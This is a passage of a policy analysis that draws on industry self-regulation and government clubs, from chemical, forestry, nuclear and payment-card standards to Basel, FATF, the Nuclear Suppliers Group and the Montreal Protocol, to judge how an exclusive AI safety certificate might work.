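In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful firm could do little by itself to improve its reputation. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, responded in the late 1980s with a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

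Chemical executives ran the association and the programme. The programme's codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company chose its own targets, graded its own progress and sent in a report signed by its chief executive. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in at least the first decade.

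Companies outside the association had little reason to join. Jennifer Nash, who studied such codes across several American industries, points out that a firm can get many of a trade association's benefits, such as the results of its lobbying, without being a member. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox counted 130 participants among roughly 1,500 chemical firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996. These were mostly large companies and owned about a third of the industry's facilities, so the programme covered a much larger share of facilities than of firms.

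King and Lenox tested whether the participants then polluted less. They used the emissions that 3,606 facilities had reported to the government between 1987 and 1996, weighting chemicals by toxicity. They compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

Participants tended to be better known and more dependent on chemicals, as one would expect in a programme meant to repair a reputation. They also tended to pollute more than similar firms. A certificate that is as easy for a careless firm to get as for a careful one can attract careless firms, because they may need the reputation more.

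Participants in Responsible Care improved no faster than other firms, and in the main comparison they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself before and after joining or leaving, the difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms had changed status. They therefore have stronger evidence that the program didn't help its members than that it made them worse. They also note that participants may have reported their emissions more thoroughly and so looked dirtier than they were.

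The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by almost half over the period. After 1990, non-members began cutting theirs faster, while members continued at about their old rate. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the firms outside it. If so, an industry label improved those firms' conduct without persuading them to join. But Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, which could have affected the two groups differently.

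In 2002 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member. Certification began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete it. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) describes one reason for the change. Laws and regulations covered 13% of the programme's original requirements in 1988 and 75% by 2002, so outsiders could no longer learn much about a company from its membership.

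Andrew King thought the reforms were working. In an article for the Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he credits the industry with responding constructively to his criticism after initial resistance. He cites later research in which participants were more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. But that research was published in 2005, the year certification started, so it can't show the effect of certification. He also reports that Responsible Care raised chemical companies' share prices by calming public fears, which would benefit shareholders whether or not the plants were safer.

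Studies with later data are less encouraging. In the published version of their study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) looked at 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

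A likely explanation is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for managing its environmental and safety risks, and a company could pass without reducing its emissions. Hassabis's proposal includes testing the product itself, by checking whether a model helps with cyber attacks. It also includes vetting staff and publishing technical details, which are practices of the kind that Responsible Care certified. The chemical industry's record is a reason to rely more on the model tests than on checks of these practices.

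### Forest owners who set up a rival label

Governments failed to agree on a binding forest convention at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992. Leading environmental groups turned instead to certifying well-managed forests, as Cashore, Auld and colleagues (2007) recount in *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?*. United Nations bodies kept discussing a convention without producing one. The talks had already failed when certification began, so certification is not to blame for the lack of a treaty, although it may have made one seem less urgent.

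The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), founded in 1993, divides its members into three groups with equal voting weight, representing environmental, social and economic interests. Timber companies may join, and any forest owner who meets the rules can be certified, so FSC comes close to an open standard. But the companies have only a third of the votes.

Many producers disliked FSC's terms. In the mid-1990s the American Forest & Paper Association, the industry's trade body, launched the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), with rules that partly followed FSC's but were more favorable to large commercial forestry. European forest owners, many of them families with small plots, complained that FSC's costs and rules suited big estates. In 1999 they founded what is now the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), which approves national schemes, including SFI.

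An uncertified producer risked losing retailers as customers. Home Depot, the largest American seller of timber for home improvement, promised in 1999 to give preference to certified wood. Like the cheaper certificate in the ten-firm example, a rival label was useful to producers because many buyers would accept it.

The sizes of the two schemes come from FSC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) and from statistics that PEFC (2025) compiled in December.

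| | FSC | PEFC |
|---|---|---|
| Certified forest | 171.4 million hectares | 296.0 million hectares |
| Certificates for firms that process or sell the wood | 68,037 | 13,977 |

PEFC certifies far more land than FSC, and nearly half of that land is SFI forest in Canada and the United States. But FSC has almost five times as many certificates among sawmills, printers, furniture makers and other firms between the forest and the customer. The comparison is rough because one certificate can cover several sites, yet it suggests that PEFC won over landowners without displacing FSC among the firms that use their wood.

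The FSC and PEFC areas can't be added together because some forests hold both certificates. BM Certification's *Double certification FSC and PEFC* gives a joint estimate of about 95 million hectares with both in mid-2020. According to PEFC (2018), 431.4 million hectares, roughly a tenth of the world's forest, had at least one certificate in mid-2017. PEFC's area has shrunk since then. The regional figures from PEFC (2019) add up to about 319 million hectares, and Europe accounts for most of the later fall. Both schemes cut off timber from Russia and Belarus after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which probably explains much of that fall.

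Certification has also spread least where forests are most at risk. Europe and North America have 82% of PEFC's certified area, and Africa has 2%. Owners in countries with strong forestry laws already do much of what a certificate requires, so meeting the rest costs them little.

*Do Private Regulations 'Ratchet Up?'* compared the written requirements of the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) and the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) in the United States. Both became more prescriptive, FSC by more, so the two schemes neither converged nor raced to the bottom. The requirements that FSC added were also more likely to cost companies money, while many of SFI's additions may have benefited them. Counting the rules would therefore show that SFI, the industry's scheme, had improved, but not that it was avoiding the expensive requirements.

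In 2016, Robert Heilmayr and Eric Lambin compared landowners in Chile and found that FSC certification reduced the clearing of natural forest more than a scheme largely developed by the industry did. The evidence comes from one country with large plantation companies, so the difference may not hold elsewhere, but it is consistent with the comparison of the written rules.

Members can also leave a certification scheme more easily when a rival is available. *Indicator sustainable forestry*, from Germany's environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), reports that the state of Hesse withdrew more than 340,000 hectares of state forest from FSC in 2024. PEFC, the rival scheme, covers more than 70% of Germany's forest.

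FSC's history weakens the claim that exclusion causes rival standards. The timber companies could have joined, but they built an alternative because they didn't like rules that campaigners could write over their objections. An AI standard with open membership and demanding tests might provoke the same response from developers. Letting developers write the rules would avoid that, but SFI's record suggests they would choose the requirements that cost them least.

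### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year a presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and by December the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Only companies in the nuclear business can take part, and INPO writes the standards with them. Every American utility with a nuclear plant joined.

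About every two years, an INPO team spends roughly two weeks at each plant. The team includes experienced staff on loan from other utilities, who watch operators at work and compare what they see with INPO's standards. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It doesn't publish the grades, but discusses them at a yearly meeting where the utilities' chief executives can see how their plants compare.

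Besides embarrassment, a poor INPO grade can bring financial and regulatory penalties. The utilities insure their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which they jointly own. It requires INPO membership and considers the grades when setting premiums. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice chosen to show the commission its assessment of a plant, and that the commission ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

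Events at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, suggest how much these outside powers matter. INPO had privately criticised the plant's management for years, with little result. In 1987 the regulator shut the plant down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that senior management was at fault, and the company's leaders left within months.

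American reactors became more reliable. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, which happen when a safety system detects a problem, fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s. The political scientist Joseph Rees gives INPO much of the credit. But the regulator also imposed many new rules after Three Mile Island, which could also explain some of the improvement. Because every plant belonged to INPO, researchers cannot compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did for the chemical industry.

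INPO's methods also spread abroad. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989 and adopted a similar system of peer reviews. Every company that runs a commercial nuclear power plant now belongs. This is a clear case of a small national club's practices spreading to nearly the whole industry. Membership did not prevent the 2011 disaster at Fukushima, however, whose owner belonged to the association.

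Several conditions made this easier for nuclear operators than it would be for AI developers. Utilities mostly served separate territories, so a company could help another plant run safely without losing customers to it. An accident anywhere could lead governments to close reactors everywhere, which gave members a reason to admit the weakest operators first. Frontier AI developers are also few and share a reputation, but they compete fiercely, and no regulator is ready to shut down a lab because of a bad peer review. Krishna's reason for excluding outsiders could apply strongly to AI, even though it hardly applied to nuclear power.

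### Standards that firms cannot refuse

Five card companies, American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa, control the security standard for payment cards. They agreed on a common version in 2004 and in 2006 founded a council to maintain it. The standard sets out how a business that handles card numbers must protect them, for example by encrypting the data and restricting who can see it. Anyone can comply with the standard, and shops and banks can comment on drafts, but the card companies have the final say on its content.

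Compliance is also nearly compulsory. A shop that takes cards has a contract with a bank, and the bank has a contract with the card networks. If the shop breaks the security rules, the network can fine the bank, which passes the fine on to the shop. In the worst case, the shop loses the right to take cards. The largest merchants need a yearly assessment, while most small ones fill in a self-assessment questionnaire.

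The standard spread quickly under this pressure. Visa reported that more than three quarters of the largest American merchants complied by the end of 2007. Merchants didn't need to see the standard as prestigious to adopt it, and a rival standard would have been useless to them because only the card networks could decide which standard to accept.

Many organisations did not stay compliant between yearly validations. Verizon, a telecoms company that also assesses payment security, found that the share still meeting every requirement when its assessors checked between validations rose from 11.1% in 2012 to 55.4% in 2016, then fell to 27.9% in 2019. The retailer Target passed an assessment in September 2013, and within three months thieves had stolen the details of about 40 million cards from its systems.

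Visa argued in 2009 that no breached company had been fully compliant at the time of the breach. This supports the requirements more than the certificates, because customers had relied on assessments that didn't find the lapses. Investigators who look closely after a theft will also usually find some lapse. Almost no similar shops operate outside the standard, so we have no good comparison and can't tell how many thefts it prevented.

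Retailers complied but kept objecting. In 2016 their American trade group, the National Retail Federation, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the card companies' control of the standard. Nevada, by contrast, has legally required businesses that accept cards to follow the standard since 2010. A standard that five companies control thus acquired legal force without the kind of international process the WTO principles describe. Large cloud providers could put similar pressure on AI developers by refusing to host models that hadn't passed a test the providers chose.

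FINRA, the body on which Hassabis models his plan, has a wide membership because of a legal requirement. A broker that deals with the American public generally has to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, and join a registered securities association. FINRA, which has more than 3,000 member firms, is the only such association.

FINRA's earlier history is better evidence of whether firms join by choice. Its predecessor opened in 1939 with voluntary membership, but federal law let it bar members from giving non-members the discounts that dealers gave each other. A firm that stayed out had to deal at the same prices as the public. This club benefit, of the kind Buchanan described, attracted most firms that sold new securities. Others stayed out, and from the 1960s the SEC supervised them directly. Congress ended that alternative in 1983 and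 made membership compulsory for nearly all of them. Voluntary membership never covered the whole industry, even with a legally protected price advantage.

Complete coverage doesn't guarantee good conduct either. In a 2019 article based on FINRA's public records, Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that about 7% of American financial advisers had a history of misconduct. Many of those who lost their jobs over it found work at another firm within a year. Advisers might behave worse without FINRA, but the records can't show whether they would, because there is no comparable group outside it.

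### The rating agencies designated in 1975

Credit rating agencies, one of Gomez's two historical cases, judge how likely a borrower is to repay. In 1975 the SEC began to let brokers hold less capital against bonds with good ratings. It accepted ratings only from "nationally recognized" agencies, so that brokers couldn't use an agency that would call anything safe, and initially gave that status to Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. Other regulators then adopted the same designation in rules for banks, insurers and money market funds. An agency without the designation could publish ratings, but many investors couldn't use them to satisfy their regulators.

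The SEC's designation of rating agencies comes closer to the critics' fears than anything else in this history. The SEC published no formal criteria, and its staff decided each application by letter. They gave most weight to whether the market already accepted an agency's ratings nationally, which was hard to achieve without the designation. Over the next 25 years the SEC approved only four more agencies, and all four became part of Fitch through mergers. Egan-Jones, a small firm that charged investors for its ratings, applied in the late 1990s and was not approved until the end of 2007.

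Gomez is therefore right that the closed designation held back entry, but the designation doesn't fully explain why three companies dominate the business. Moody's and Standard & Poor's were already the leaders before 1975, and investors have reason to prefer a few familiar scales that let them compare bonds. In 2006 Congress replaced the old system with published criteria and a deadline for the SEC's decision. About ten agencies now hold the designation, and some newer ones have won a good share of the market for rating complex securities. But the three original agencies still account for roughly 95% of all outstanding ratings.

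That figure may mean that the designation never mattered much and the same three would have led anyway, or that thirty years of protection gave them a lead that open entry could no longer undo. The record isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but the second is a reason to open an AI certificate to applicants early, before customers get used to a short list.

The agencies' failures are well known. They rated the energy company Enron a safe investment until four days before its bankruptcy in 2001. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. The designation probably contributed to these failures, because investors who needed a rating to satisfy a regulator had to buy one even if they doubted it, so an agency with a poor record lost less business than it should have.

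But the agencies also had a conflict of interest that the SEC didn't create. Around 1970, Moody's began charging bond issuers instead of the investors who read the ratings. Issuers could then choose whichever agency rated them most generously. Under those conditions, more competition can make ratings worse. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn tested this in a 2011 article by tracing Fitch's growth across industries. Where Fitch won a larger share of the market, Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings, and their ratings predicted defaults less accurately.

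AI developers that choose and pay their own testers could shop around in the same way. Admitting more testing bodies would weaken the incumbents' hold on the market, but it would make the tests more reliable only if someone other than the developer chose the tester.

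## Evidence from clubs of governments

Unlike the forest campaigners and the chemical industry, members of a club of governments can write the club's standard into their own law and press other governments to copy it. Small groups of governments have tried this with bank capital, money laundering, nuclear exports, the ozone layer and counterfeit goods, with very different results.

### Bank capital rules from Basel

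When the West German bank Herstatt failed in 1974, the damage spread through currency and banking markets abroad. At the end of that year, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a set of rich countries, founded what is now the Basel Committee so that their countries' bank supervisors could work together. In 1988 the Committee agreed its first standard for capital, the money from shareholders and similar sources that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors lose money.

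This standard, Basel I, required a bank to have capital worth at least 8% of its assets after weighting them for risk. Company loans counted at full value, most home mortgages at half, and loans to rich countries' governments at zero. A bank with $100 million of each had $150 million in weighted assets and so needed $12 million in capital.

The Basel Committee's own history gives two motives for its capital standard. Members worried that big banks were running short of capital after the Latin American debt crisis, and they wanted to remove the advantage of banks in countries with looser rules. The second motive gave members a reason to want outsiders to adopt the standard, because a foreign bank with less capital could undercut theirs. In Krishna's trade model, by contrast, members profit from excluding outsiders.

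The Basel Committee has no legal power over anyone, but by 2005 regulators in more than 120 countries were reportedly applying Basel I (Jones and Zeitz, 2017, *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards*). Many of these countries had small banks that did no business abroad. *The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries* (Jones, 2020) examines why such countries also adopted the much more complicated Basel II (2004) and Basel III (2010–2017). Jones and her co-authors studied eleven poorer countries and regions and interviewed more than 200 regulators, bankers and other experts.

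Countries rarely adopted the Basel standards mainly out of concern about financial risk. Politicians in Ghana, Rwanda and Kenya wanted to attract investors and turn their capitals into financial centres. Nigeria's large banks wanted to reassure regulators in countries where they hoped to open branches. Regulators talked regularly with foreign colleagues who regarded the standards as best practice, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) pushed for adoption in French-speaking West Africa. In January 2016, three days after sanctions were lifted, the governor of Iran's central bank announced that he would move quickly to adopt the latest Basel rules.

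This is good evidence for Hassabis's idea that a label can attract outsiders without a legal requirement. *Regulatory convergence in the financial periphery* (Jones and Zeitz, 2019) adds statistical evidence that the standards spread through cross-border ties of this kind. But a regulator who adopts the standard to impress investors needs only to look compliant, and many did no more than that. The table shows how many of 18 components of Basel II and III each of Jones's cases had adopted by January 2019.

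| Jones's assessment | Cases and components adopted |
|---|---|
| Ambitious | Pakistan 14, Rwanda 10, West African monetary union 10, Ghana 8 |
| Selective | Tanzania 8, Kenya 7, Bolivia 5 |
| On paper, without enforcement | Nigeria 6, Angola 5, Vietnam 3 |
| None | Ethiopia 0 |

A simple count would put Nigeria ahead of Bolivia. Nigeria's regulators wanted the rules but hesitated to enforce them, because doing so might have forced them to intervene in several fragile banks. In Angola, banks lent to political insiders, often without collateral. The government therefore had reason to adopt rules that would keep Angolan banks connected to the rest of the world, but just as much reason not to apply them.

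A 2015 survey covered a wider group of 100 jurisdictions outside the Committee. Of these, 71 said they applied at least one part of Basel II, but the average was 3.52 parts out of ten. For Basel III the average was 1.34 out of eight. Regulators reported these figures themselves, and those who had adopted something were probably more likely to reply, so the true averages may be lower.

Some of this selectivity was sensible. Basel II can require over 200 million calculations for a large bank, while a clerk could work out the Basel I figure by hand. The World Bank, the IMF and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, had advised countries with limited supervisory capacity to put basic supervision first. Many Committee members apply the full rules only to their largest banks. The Global Economic Governance Programme's *Mind the gap* (2018) warns that a poorer country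 that adopts all the rules may divert scarce supervisors from more urgent work. It also points out that telling such a country to go slowly leaves it with no other way to show investors that its banks are safe. An AI standard with a single demanding certificate would create the same problem for governments with few model testers.

The countries that adopted the rules gained a say late, if at all. In March 2009 the Committee admitted large emerging economies including China, India and Brazil, and in June it announced that Indonesia and South Africa would also join (Basel Committee, 2009). It now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions. Only two of the world's 84 low- and lower-middle-income countries, India and Indonesia, had a seat when Jones wrote, and she reports that the richer members still dominated discussion. *Mind the gap* also criticized the absence of such countries from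 the group through which the Committee consults outsiders. That group now includes Angola, Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda and Vietnam, according to the Basel Committee's *Organisation and governance*, but the Committee still makes the decisions.

Members don't always apply their own rules on time either. Basel Committee members agreed to put the final parts of Basel III into effect from January 2023, but by 30 September 2026 only 47% of member jurisdictions had finished, according to the Committee's count. Mondaq's *splintering of the international capital framework* reports that the EU and Britain delayed parts of the rules to see what the United States would do. A government that fears for its banks' competitiveness has a reason to wait even when it helped write the rule, and similar delays are likely in an AI club whose members compete as hard as banks do.

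There was no universal negotiation on bank capital for the Basel Committee to displace. In 1997 it published a simpler set of Core Principles for supervision, with help from supervisors outside the Group of Ten. The IMF and the World Bank, to which nearly all countries belong, now assess countries against those principles, although not all countries took part in negotiating them.

### Lists of countries that fall short on money laundering

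G7 leaders launched the Financial Action Task Force in Paris in 1989 with 16 members. The next year it issued 40 recommendations on how governments should stop criminals from passing illegal money through banks, and after September 2001 it added rules against financing terrorism. It now has 40 members, two of them regional organisations. Nine affiliated regional bodies bring the number of jurisdictions committed to its standards to more than 200. Countries in these bodies evaluate one another using the Task Force's standards and can send delegates to its meetings, but the full members make the decisions.

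The Task Force also publishes lists of countries that fall short. In June 2000 it named 15 jurisdictions as uncooperative, none of them members. One was Russia, which changed its laws, came off the list in 2002 and joined the Task Force in 2003. The Task Force now keeps two lists. A country that does badly in its evaluation usually gets about a year to fix the problems. If it doesn't, it goes on the "grey list" with an agreed plan, and it comes off once inspectors confirm that it has carried out the plan. The worst cases go on a "blacklist", which at the end of 2025 consisted of Iran, Myanmar and North Korea. The Task Force asks all countries to apply extra checks to business with those three, and to place further restrictions on business with Iran and North Korea.

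Grey-listing carries no formal sanction, but Morse (2019) argues in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* that banks and investors penalize listed countries by treating the list as a warning and moving money elsewhere. This should work when banks and investors trust the assessor and the listed country has to compete for capital. Morse found that listed countries were more likely than others to bring their laws against terrorist financing up to the Task Force's standard. That comparison may understate the effect, since a country that changes its law during the one-year grace period never appears on the list.

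Economists have tried to measure the penalty. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an IMF paper, found a statistically significant fall in capital inflows, estimated at 7.6% of GDP on average. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank paper, gives a much smaller estimate of between 1.3% and 2.6% of quarterly GDP.

The smaller estimate has better support. The Task Force puts countries on the grey list because of problems in their financial systems, and investors may already have been leaving because of those problems. The second paper partly addresses this by testing for a sudden change when the Task Force publishes its decision. It finds that inflows drop by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points, which would still be enough to worry a finance minister.

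Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in a conference draft titled *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, present results that they say confirm earlier doubts that market pressure makes listed governments change their laws. Listing could also work through embarrassment among peers or diplomatic pressure from the Task Force's powerful members. The difference matters a good deal for AI, because a private certificate would be backed by customers but not by finance ministries. It also complicates Tom Wheeler's claim that the Task Force worked because non-compliance carried real penalties. The penalties are probably real, but it is less clear whether they come from markets or from other governments.

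Like the Basel rules, the recommendations were easier to put into law than into practice. From 2013 the Task Force graded countries on both their laws and whether their systems worked. It also began to list its own members when they fell short. Iceland went on the grey list in 2019, Turkey in 2021 and South Africa in 2023, and all three have since come off. Including members makes the list more credible to outside investors and harder for non-members to dismiss as a weapon.

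If an AI body published the names of developers that had failed a test or refused to take it, it would also spare buyers from guessing why a developer had no certificate, as they must when certification is by invitation only.

The United Nations General Assembly had already adopted a convention against terrorist financing in 1999, but only four states had ratified it by September 2001. Nearly every state has now done so. The main reasons were the September 11 attacks, which made governments everywhere want such an agreement, and a binding Security Council resolution. But the Task Force, a small club, also strengthened the convention by recommending that countries ratify it. In 2005 the Security Council in turn urged all states to follow the Task Force's recommendations.

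### Exporters of nuclear technology

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then authorised secret talks with other exporters. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* names the seven founders of the resulting Nuclear Suppliers Group as Canada, France, Japan, West Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), they included nearly all the states that could build and export nuclear technology.

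The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was already open to all states. Under it, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and all parties promise to share peaceful nuclear technology. A committee of exporters within the treaty had begun to list sensitive equipment. But France had not joined the treaty, and an exporters' agreement without France would have sent customers to French companies. The new club could include France because it didn't require treaty membership.

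Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agree on common conditions for exports and tell each other when they refuse a sale, so that a buyer can't just go to another member. In 1992 they decided to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that open all their nuclear facilities to international inspectors, except for the five nuclear-armed states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By 2023 the group had grown to 48 participating governments. Argentina, South Africa and Brazil joined in the 1990s after accepting inspections they had long resisted. All three had changed governments or political systems in the meantime, so the wish to trade was at most one of several reasons.

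A country can buy nuclear technology without joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group if it accepts inspections, so most outsiders have lost little by staying out. But India, which kept its weapons and refused full inspections, could buy hardly any reactors or uranium abroad, and by 2008 a fuel shortage was holding back its power stations. Even so, it did not accept the group's terms, and spent decades designing and building its own reactors.

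Instead, the members granted India an exemption on 6 September 2008, although some were reluctant. The United States had pressed for it because it wanted closer relations with India. India promised to separate its civilian and military plants and to keep its pause on testing, but it did not sign the treaty or give up its weapons. We would expect this from Hagen and Schneider's models when an outsider has a large market that a leading member wants to enter. A smaller country would have had less chance. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and did not get it.

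India applied for full membership in the Nuclear Suppliers Group in May 2016, although it could already buy fuel and reactors. The group decides by consensus, so India could not join while China and several others insisted that new members must have signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Prestige was probably part of India's motive, but membership would also have given it a vote on future rules. In 2011 the group had tightened its rules on the most sensitive equipment, which in effect excluded India again from that part of the trade. A developer that already qualifies for an AI certificate would have the same reason to want a seat on the body that sets the threshold, since that body could later raise it.

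Many states outside the group complain that they never had a say in its decisions. The Non-Aligned Movement, which represents most developing countries, has argued at the treaty's review conferences that exporters' clubs obstruct the peaceful trade promised in the treaty. The exemption for India added a second grievance, because India had not given up the option of nuclear weapons but received most of the access to technology that other countries had been given in return for doing so.

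Members have also defied the group. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*, Russia sent nuclear fuel to India in January 2001 although 32 of 34 members had declared that the shipment would contradict Russia's commitments. Russia cited safety, and both Russia and China relied on older contracts for other sales, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. The group can't fine or expel a member for disagreeing with the rest.

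The exporters' club both helped and hurt the universal treaty. At the 1995 conference that made the treaty permanent, the parties endorsed full inspections as a condition for new supplies, a rule the exporters had adopted three years earlier. In 2008 the club weakened that condition by exempting an important customer, a decision in which most of the treaty's parties had no part.

### A penalty and a fund to protect the ozone layer

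The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Any state could take part in the United Nations negotiations, so the Protocol is not an exclusive standard in the sense used here. But from 1983 a small group, made up of Canada, the United States and a few Nordic countries, met to draft proposals for strict controls, which they took to the open negotiations. About two dozen governments signed the Protocol on the first day.

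Like Nordhaus's climate club, the Protocol penalised outsiders through trade. Its parties banned imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties from 1990, and exports to non-parties from 1993. Further bans covered products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out could lose both its suppliers and some of its customers. It could avoid the bans without signing if it showed that it was meeting the Protocol's limits.

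The Protocol also gave developing countries with low consumption ten extra years to comply. China and India still stayed out, arguing that rich countries had caused the damage and should pay for the substitutes. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund with $160 million for its first three years, or $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion for projects such as converting refrigerator factories. Its executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries.

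The order of events suggests that these two countries wanted money before they would join, although the import ban was beginning to take effect at about the same time. They also gained influence. Since 1990, the parties have been able to vote to tighten limits on chemicals the Protocol already covers, which takes a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. In September 2009 the Protocol became one of the first treaties that every member of the United Nations had ratified.

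The Montreal Protocol came closer to universal rules than any other case, but conditions were unusually favourable. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that the benefits to the United States of cutting CFCs would be many times the costs, even if it acted alone, because fewer Americans would get skin cancer. Only a few companies made most of the chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler concluded in 1997 that the cuts countries made before 1990 were about what we would expect from governments acting in their own interest. If they are right, the treaty's penalty and fund mattered mainly later, when the cuts became deeper and poorer countries had to take part.

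Frontier AI has few producers, as ozone-depleting chemicals did. Unlike the makers of those chemicals, no AI developer yet sells a safe substitute for a dangerous model. Governments also disagree far more about the size of the danger than they did about ozone loss once scientists had explained the hole over Antarctica.

### The agreement that its own members rejected

In October 2007 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Switzerland announced plans for an Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement. It would set stricter rules for enforcing trademarks and copyright, from border seizures to penalties for online piracy. Developing countries had resisted tougher enforcement in the two universal bodies that already dealt with the subject, the World Trade Organization and the World Intellectual Property Organization (a UN agency). The founders expected to agree on a high standard among themselves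 and bring others in afterwards.

Eleven parties, counting the EU as one, negotiated the agreement between 2008 and 2010. Australia, Canada, South Korea, Mexico, Morocco, New Zealand and Singapore joined the original four, while China, India and Brazil did not take part. The negotiators kept their drafts confidential until April 2010, by which time several had leaked. The agreement would let any WTO member apply to join once it was in force, but existing members would set the terms.

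Outsiders objected before the text was finished. India and China complained at the WTO in 2010 that the agreement would upset a balance that all members had negotiated. Dutch customs officers had recently seized shipments of Indian generic medicines that were passing through the Netherlands on their way to other countries, and India feared the new rules would encourage more seizures.

But opponents inside the EU, not India and China, stopped the agreement. Early in 2012 large crowds protested in Poland and then in other countries, mostly out of fear that it would lead to surveillance of internet users. On 4 July the European Parliament rejected it by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions. The agreement needed six ratifications to take effect, but only Japan ratified it.

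Secrecy caused much of the damage. The final text dropped some of the most alarming ideas in the leaked drafts, such as cutting off repeat copyright infringers from the internet, but by then many people did not believe the negotiators' assurances. Gampfer's worry that small clubs lack legitimacy at home applies here. An AI body can defend keeping some test questions secret, but keeping its membership terms or draft standards secret would repeat the negotiators' mistake of 2008.

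The agreement's founders turned to a small group because the universal forums were stuck, and those forums were still stuck when the agreement failed. Some of its provisions reappeared in later trade agreements between smaller groups of countries.

### Penalties, entry, help and a voice

The five clubs differ in how much outsiders lose, how they can join, what help they get and how much influence they have after joining.

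| Club | Penalty for staying out | Entry | Help with compliance | Say for late joiners | Effect on a universal forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee | Doubts among investors and foreign regulators | Membership by invitation, but anyone may adopt the rules | Advice from the IMF and World Bank | Weak, though wider since 2009 | No such forum on bank capital existed |
| Financial Action Task Force | Listing, with some loss of capital | Full membership by invitation; regional bodies take in nearly everyone else | Training and advice, mostly from other organisations | Limited for countries in regional bodies | Strengthened a UN convention |
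| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Severe for countries that refuse full inspections, small for others | By consensus of the members | Little | A veto for each new member | Strengthened the treaty in 1995, weakened it in 2008 |
| Montreal Protocol | Loss of trade in the chemicals and some products | Any state | A fund and ten extra years | Voting rules that protect developing countries | Was itself universal |
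| Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement | None | On terms set by members, after it took effect | Little | None over the original text | Left it unchanged |

The Montreal Protocol, which combined a penalty with open entry, money and a vote, got the fullest participation. Because it had all four features at once, we can't tell which mattered most. We can learn a little more from changes within a single case. China and India joined the protocol only after other governments had agreed to pay, even though it already included the trade penalty. India sought a vote in the nuclear exporters' group eight years after the group had lifted most of its penalty on India.

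The penalties that worked best also targeted conduct that an outsider could change. A country could leave the grey list by amending its laws and enforcing them, or escape the ozone bans by meeting the limits. India could have ended its isolation only by giving up weapons it considered essential, and it held out for 34 years. An AI developer could likewise escape a penalty for failing a safety test by fixing its model, but it couldn't escape one based on its nationality.

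The Basel and Task Force cases suggest that reputational penalties spread laws more easily than they change what banks and officials do. Changing behavior also requires an assessor who checks whether the law is working in practice and is willing to embarrass a country where it isn't. The Task Force's evaluators do this for more than 200 jurisdictions. The Basel Committee reviews its own members but leaves nearly all other countries to the IMF and the World Bank, whose assessments don't cover the newer capital rules.

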